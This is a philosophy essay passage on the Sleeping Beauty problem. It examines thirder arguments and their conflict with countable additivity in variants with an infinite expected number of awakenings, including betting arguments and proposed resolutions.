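One argument adapts Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty". On Sunday, the researchers tell Beauty that each awakening will be in a room of a different bright color. Monday's room is red, but she doesn't know this. Learning that Monday's room is red would give her no evidence about the coin, because she will wake on Monday either way. Her Sunday credence in heads, given a red Monday, is therefore 1/2. Learning only that one of her rooms will be red would favor tails, because she sees more rooms after tails. Weatherson argues that when she wakes and sees red walls, she learns only that one of her rooms is red. A red Monday entails this, so learning it leaves her credence in heads, given a red Monday, at 1/2.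 Since she is looking at red walls, "Monday's room is red" is now equivalent to "today is Monday".

But if the weaker fact is all she learns, it also settles her credence in heads outright. Suppose the researchers draw the colors at random from a set of six. In Three-Day Beauty, the chance that one of her rooms is red is 1/6 after heads and 3/6 after tails. On seeing red walls, her credence in heads should therefore be

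(1/6) / (1/6 + 3/6) = 1/4,

which is the general rule's answer. To arrive at the sample credence of 1/5, she would have to think red twice as likely for Tuesday's room as for Monday's or Wednesday's, and the random draw excludes that. Weatherson can't easily dismiss the colored version as a different problem, because he argues that the colors make no important difference. The draw does need a finite stock of colors, so this version yields the general rule only when the number of awakenings has a limit.

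Weatherson's other argument, like Elga's, has the coin tossed on Monday night. By Lewis's Principal Principle, Beauty should match her credence to a known chance unless she has inadmissible evidence, and Weatherson thinks she has none if today is Monday. His argument doesn't require anyone to tell Beauty the day, so it avoids Joseph Halpern's objection that the possibility of hearing the day undermines the assumption that her awakenings are indistinguishable. Lewis would still disagree, since he held that "today is Monday" is evidence about the future.

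Weatherson relies on the first awakening being special because it can come before the random event. But the researchers can arrange for later awakenings to have the same feature. If three equally likely hypotheses bring one, two and three awakenings, First Day and Last Day give equal credence to every possible awakening except Tuesday in the three-awakening experiment. Suppose the researchers decide one night at a time. On Monday night, a random device ends the experiment with chance 1/3. If the experiment continues, they toss a fair coin on Tuesday night to decide whether to wake Beauty on Wednesday. When she wakes on Tuesday, that toss is still to come, and she has no more inadmissible evidence about it than she had on Monday about the device. So, given that it is Tuesday, two and three awakenings are equally likely, and the sixth awakening gets the same credence as the other five. Her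 credences in the three hypotheses are therefore 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, as the general rule requires, and she has not used indifference to reach them.

The same step works on every night of a longer experiment. If every number of awakenings is possible, matching the chances each day and applying Last Day together give every awakening under h the credence a × Ch(h). Every number is possible in the earlier example, where the chance of k awakenings is proportional to 1/k², so the conflict with countable additivity returns. The case with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on awakenings leaves some freedom, because no version of it ends on the third, fifth, sixth or seventh awakening. To avoid this result in the other cases, a thirder needs a reason to match the chances on Monday that does not apply on later days, or she must give up Last Day, and with it this derivation of one-third.

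Last Day is the easier of the two principles to challenge. The Wednesday argument concerns Beauty's credences on her actual last awakening, whereas the puzzle is about her credences on her first. These are certain to be the same awakening only if the coin landed heads. Weatherson finds it plausible that the principle holds however the coin lands, but admits he has no argument against someone who denies it. In 2011 he had called it dubious to infer that awakenings call for the same credences because they are indistinguishable, which is one possible defence of the principle.

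### A route through Beauty's dreams

Ackermans has a newer argument for one-third that starts before Beauty wakes. Suppose she has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she doesn't know which day it is and has no evidence about the toss, so her credence in heads is 1/2. She assigns part of that 1/2 to heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2.

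Showing that Beauty's credence in heads is below 1/2 requires no indifference between days. To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans also assumes that the day and the toss are independent while she dreams, and that she gives Monday and Tuesday equal credence. He justifies the equal credence by symmetry or by Elga's indifference principle. Each of the four combinations of day and outcome then gets 1/4, and ruling out one of the two heads combinations leaves heads with 1/3.

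Given the equality, the argument leads back to the general rule in the same way as the Sleeping Ugly argument. Three-Day Beauty has six combinations, each with credence 1/6. Waking rules out two of them, so heads gets 1/4. As with Ugly, if the experiment has no last possible day, the dreaming Beauty violates countable additivity before anyone wakes her.

She could instead favor earlier days. If her credence halves with each day, she can satisfy countable additivity however fast the number of awakenings grows. But in the original puzzle, a dreamer who thinks Monday twice as likely as Tuesday wakes with a credence of 2/5 in heads. If the coin toss and the day are independent, only equal credence in the two days makes it exactly 1/3.

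## If the conflict is real, what should give way?

A thirder who can't avoid the general rule has to choose a response to experiments with an infinite expected number of awakenings. She can keep both principles and accept that Beauty will violate one of them, or she can give up countable additivity. She can also attribute the conflict to the infinite expectation, or deny that the story is detailed enough to have an answer.

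### Keeping both principles

Ross thought it most plausible to keep both thirdism and countable additivity. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* quotes his view that there are "contexts in which full rationality is impossible".

Betting arguments show why neither principle is easy to drop. Their result depends on whether a bet counts at every awakening, as Every Awakening Legitimacy requires, or only once per run, which Ross calls Single Awakening Legitimacy.

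Suppose Beauty has the halfer's credences in the St. Petersburg case, 1/2 in hypothesis 1 and 1/4 in hypothesis 2. At each awakening, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $2 if hypothesis 1 is true and loses $3 if hypothesis 2 is true. By her credences, the bet is worth 1/2 × $2 − 1/4 × $3 = $0.25, so she accepts. But she will accept it twice under hypothesis 1 and four times under hypothesis 2, so her expected total is 1/2 × $4 − 1/4 × $12 = −$1. If only one bet per run counts, she expects to gain $0.25.

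When every awakening counts, a bookmaker can do this to anyone who is more confident of one hypothesis than of another, and countably additive credences in the hypotheses can't all be equal. If Beauty makes them all equal, they are all 0, and a different set of bets guarantees her a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes such bets in a story about Satan and the archangel Gabriel. For every n, Beauty would accept a bet in which she pays $2 if the first heads came on toss n and receives $1/2^n otherwise, because her credence in losing it is 0. But she is certain to lose one of the bets, which costs her $2, and the others bring in less than $1 altogether.

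Ross's view leaves open which credences Beauty should have. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a way to advise people who have no best option. If God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, no choice is best, but two years is better than one. Similarly, Beauty might spread her credence evenly over the first hundred hypotheses or, better, over the first thousand. But she would then give no credence to any later hypothesis, although each has a positive chance. It also isn't clear why this would be better than following the chances.

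There is also a general objection to accepting a dilemma. If nobody can satisfy two principles together, it is natural to conclude that one of them is false. Beauty has only woken up, so she didn't create her own conflict as someone does who promises to be in two places at once. Ross's view is therefore most attractive if neither principle has a weakness of its own.

### Giving up countable additivity

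A thirder who follows de Finetti and gives every hypothesis credence 0 must also give up conglomerability. This is the principle that if a claim has probability x given each member of a partition, then it has probability x. (A partition is a set of exclusive possibilities that covers every case.)

Weatherson's 2005 paper on indifference illustrates the drawback. Dr Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and written a serial number in invisible ink on each one's left leg, starting with 0 for the original. He has also made them all immortal, and every fifty years he wipes their memories and records the number of wipes on their right legs. Morgan knows all this but can't tell which duplicate she is or how many wipes she has had. Let L and R be the numbers on her left and right legs. How likely is it that L is at least as large as R?

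Suppose L is 57. Then L ≥ R is true for the 58 values of R from 0 to 57 and false for infinitely many others, so if Morgan treats all values alike, the probability that L ≥ R is 0. The same holds for any other value of L. If instead R is 68, L ≥ R is false for only 68 values of L and true for infinitely many, so its probability is 1, as it is for any other value of R. Conglomerability would make the unconditional probability of L ≥ R both 0 and 1, so Morgan can avoid contradiction only by rejecting it.

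The thirder's credences in the St. Petersburg case have the same defect. We can sort the possible numbers of tosses into trios with one odd number and two even ones, such as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8} and {5, 10, 12}. If the researchers tell Beauty which trio contains the actual number, the thirder's rule makes its three members equally likely, so her credence that the number is odd will be 1/3 whichever trio they name. If they use trios with two odd numbers instead, such as {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4} and {9, 11, 6}, it will be 2/3. She can therefore choose her future credence by choosing which set of trios to ask about. Arntzenius and colleagues, who use such trios in their discussion of infinite lotteries, accept results of this kind but acknowledge them as a drawback.

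Weatherson finds conglomerability more plausible than Elga's indifference principle, so he treats Morgan's case as evidence against indifference. A thirder could reply that Morgan's case involves infinitely many duplicates, whereas the general rule needs indifference only among finitely many awakenings. Weatherson tries to block this reply in the last section of his paper. In his example, Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise Dr Evil releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him, tells them the same story and rolls again. If this roll is a six, he tortures both duplicates, and if not, he makes two new duplicates of each. If no six ever comes, which has chance 0, he tortures everyone. Odysseus doesn't know whether he is the original. Given any particular serial number, his probability of torture is 1/6, the chance of a six on his own group's roll. But given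 any particular total number of people, it is more than 1/2, because the last group always contains more than half of them.

This is very close to Ross's case, with people in place of awakenings. Every outcome with a positive chance involves finitely many people, but the expected number of people is infinite, because each further roll roughly doubles the total while the chance of getting that far falls by only a sixth. This infinite expectation explains the conflict better than the "merest possibility" of infinitely many duplicates, which Weatherson blames. If any of four faces ended the process, endless rolling would still be possible with chance 0, but the expected number of people would be 3, and Odysseus could have countably additive credences that respect both indifference and the chances.

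Weatherson proposes replacing single credences with ranges of probabilities. Beauty could then treat her two tails awakenings alike by giving them the same range, without holding that they are equally probable. But if she keeps Elga's other equality and makes that range as wide as possible, her credence in heads becomes the whole range from 0 to 1/2 instead of one-third.

### Is the axiom a requirement of rationality?

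These costs matter less if rational people can violate the axiom anyway. The bets against Gabriel seem to show that they can't, but Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an infinite series of bets can also trap someone whose credences are countably additive. In an example they take from Vann McGee, Ivan offers Bill bets on a fair coin that he will toss until it lands tails:

- Bet 1 costs Bill $1 if tails never comes and pays him $3 if it comes on toss 1.
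- Bet 2 costs him $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 costs him $10 if tails comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3.

The series continues in this way. Each bet is favorable, but Bill's winnings on one bet are always $1 less than his loss on the next, so taking them all guarantees a loss of $1. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that deals can be worth taking individually and still be disastrous together, and that being vulnerable to a sure loss from an infinite set of bets is not a sign of irrationality.

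Lopez-Wild answers in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that such traps work only because the stakes grow without limit. He would allow an infinite series of bets only if the expected value of the first n bets approaches that of the whole series as n grows, and he argues that such series can exploit only people who violate countable additivity. But by Gabriel's own credences, Satan's bets fail this test too. The first n bets have an expected value close to $1, while the whole series is certain to lose more than $1. Limiting the total money at stake would separate the two cases but would not settle the dispute. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe Eve, whom Satan offers infinitely many slices of a single apple. Each slice is worth taking, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

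McCutcheon has a betting argument that needs only finitely many bets. Suppose someone, like the thirder in the St. Petersburg case, has credence 0 in each whole number but is certain that one will come up. She will see five independently chosen numbers, one at a time. Before each, she can pay $1 for a ticket that returns $2 if that number is larger than all the earlier ones. Only finitely many numbers are not larger, and she gives them a total credence of 0, so she buys every ticket.

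Suppose that 120 such people see the same five numbers, each in a different order, and bet from a shared account. They buy 600 tickets. Everyone's ticket on the largest number wins. The ticket on the second-largest wins only for the half who see that number before the largest, the ticket on the third-largest wins for a third of the 120, and so on. At most 120 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 274 tickets win, so together they pay $600 and receive no more than $548. With more numbers and larger prizes, the argument works against any violation of the axiom.

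This avoids the doubt about infinite sets of bets, but the loss is now a group's, and its members have different information. A member who sees the numbers in increasing order wins every time. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Hansel and Gretel share their winnings, learn different things about where a dart landed, and make sensible bets that together lose money. They attribute the loss to the lack of a binding agreement, and a critic of McCutcheon's argument could do the same.

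Easwaran also has an argument that doesn't use bets. He holds that no lottery can give every ticket a better chance than the same ticket has in another lottery with one winner. If it could, every ticket holder would gain by switching lotteries, although only one of them can win. But de Finetti's lottery gives every ticket a probability of 0, so every ticket would have a better chance in a lottery that gives ticket n a probability of 1/2^n. He concludes that de Finetti's assignment is not a probability function. When a thirder who gives up countable additivity wakes, her credence in every hypothesis about the number of tosses falls in the same way, although she remains certain that one of them is true.

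De Finetti's followers object that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop. If the reasons for it also applied to uncountable collections, they would rule out picking a random point on a line. Easwaran replies that his principle does not extend that far, because no assignment can give every one of uncountably many points a positive probability. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022) defends de Finetti's side. It finds that when probabilities are compared without using numbers, an argument against fair countable lotteries also applies to uniform distributions over a continuous range.

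Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity but defends the weaker rule that if each of countably many claims has probability 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. Otherwise, he argues, someone could be certain of every premise of a valid argument but not of its conclusion. This rule is enough to exclude de Finetti's lottery, in which "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on all have probability 1, although some ticket must win.

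Howson's rule also excludes the thirder's zero credences in every infinite-expectation case, so she can't avoid the conflict by rejecting only countable additivity. She would also have to deny that certainty in infinitely many premises carries over to what follows from them. De Finetti was willing to accept such surprises, which he thought inevitable when moving from the finite to the infinite. Howson's rule has to be limited to countable collections, because otherwise it would exclude choosing a point at random from a line. Howson defends the limit by arguing that we can measure a point's position only to within some interval, and that a line divides into only countably many intervals.

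### Blaming the infinite expectation

McCutcheon's preprint, which he posted in August 2013, defends both countable additivity and the legitimacy of thirder reasoning. He traces the trouble to infinite expectations and proposes a requirement called Finite Expectation. If P(h) is Beauty's credence in a hypothesis and N(h) is the number of awakenings it brings, then the sum

P(1)N(1) + P(2)N(2) + P(3)N(3) + …

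must be finite.

He supports this with a story in which a judge sentences Beauty to a St. Petersburg experiment with mildly unpleasant awakenings. Two rival groups of scientists, Dull and Duller, have each worked out how many times they would wake her. She doesn't know either number and has chosen Dull arbitrarily. The judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to Duller. She has no reason to expect a worse number from Duller, so she accepts.

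Dull then reveals its number, say 8, and the judge offers to let her switch back for twice that many awakenings. Sixteen is finite, whereas half of Duller's unknown number still has an infinite expected value, so she accepts again. Whatever number Dull reveals, she makes two trades that each look good to her and ends up with twice her original sentence.

The halfer's credences also violate Finite Expectation in the St. Petersburg case, because her sum is the expected number of awakenings. McCutcheon concludes that nobody can be fully rational in that case, so the conflict between the two principles at best "recycles" an existing dilemma. McCutcheon still calls thirder reasoning a "red herring" in Ross's argument in the fifth version of the paper, *This is the end, Beautiful friend* (2014).

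However, if Finite Expectation applies to credences on waking, as McCutcheon states it, the thirder can violate it when the halfer does not. Suppose the chance of k awakenings is proportional to 1/k³. Both camps then have countably additive credences, and the halfer's expected number of awakenings is finite. But the thirder's credences are proportional to 1/k², and multiplying them by k gives terms proportional to 1/k, which have no finite sum.

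His argument also needs Beauty's dislike of further awakenings to have no upper limit. If there were a limit to how bad a sentence could be for her, she would refuse to switch back when Dull's number was very large. McCutcheon finds such a limit hard to accept, because it would make Beauty almost indifferent between very long stretches of pleasure and pain. Arntzenius and colleagues also think that a rational person's preferences can be unbounded, but they hold that such a person may lose out without being irrational. If Beauty didn't mind waking at all, she would have no reason to care about the trades, but the general rule and countable additivity would still conflict.

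McCutcheon adds that nobody could carry out the experiment in our world, or anywhere with a steady risk of death. This explains why the conflict has no practical importance, but it helps a thirder only if the chance of such an experiment is exactly zero. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the researchers will run the St. Petersburg experiment instead of the original one, the expected number of awakenings is still infinite, so Beauty still has no countably additive credences. Arntzenius and colleagues call banning infinite cases from decision theory a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort.

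### Calling the case underdescribed

Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, denies that Ross has found a conflict between requirements of rationality. He thinks readers fill in the details of probability puzzles by convention. When a puzzle has a goat behind one of three doors, they treat the doors as equally likely, although a real contestant might smell the goat. He thinks convention also explains the starting weight of 1/4 on each combination of day and outcome in the original Sleeping Beauty problem.

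With infinitely many possible days, the convention "assume uniformity" conflicts with the convention "assume coherence", which includes countable additivity. Russell concludes that the story doesn't settle what the probabilities are "without more to go on".

He doesn't supply the missing details, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose Beauty starts with a weight of 1/2^d for day d, whatever the coin does, and then rules out the days on which she would be asleep. In the St. Petersburg case, hypothesis n keeps a weight of 1/2^n × (1 − 1/2^(2^n)). These weights have a finite sum, so they can be rescaled to give credences of about 44%, 27% and 14% in the first three hypotheses. But when the same prior is applied to the original puzzle, heads keeps 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and tails keeps 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8, so her credence in heads is 2/5 instead of one-third.

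Commenters on *Breaking the SIA with an exponentially sleeping beauty* discussed a similar difficulty. One noted that uniform distributions over infinite sets fail in other subjects too, and suggested giving less weight to more complex worlds. Another asked whether this weighting would change the original answer, since the tails world seems slightly more complex than the heads world.

Russell's diagnosis also doesn't quite fit Ross's argument, which never assumes that infinitely many days are equally likely. It needs only indifference within each hypothesis and the chances of the hypotheses. Those chances are given in the story, so Russell would have to explain why that information is not enough.

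In online discussions, some people reply that "how probable is it?" has no answer until someone says what Beauty stands to gain or lose. If she wins or loses once per run, she should bet according to the chances. If she wins or loses at every awakening, a ticket that pays $1 per awakening under hypothesis n is worth 1/2^n × 2^n = $1 in expectation for every n. This makes her indifferent about which hypothesis to bet on, but it doesn't give her credences that sum to 1. If she cares only about expected winnings, she would bet as if her credence in hypothesis 1 were 0. She would turn down $1 million per awakening under hypothesis 1 for one cent per awakening under all the others, because the first offer is worth $1 million in expectation and the second is worth an infinite amount.
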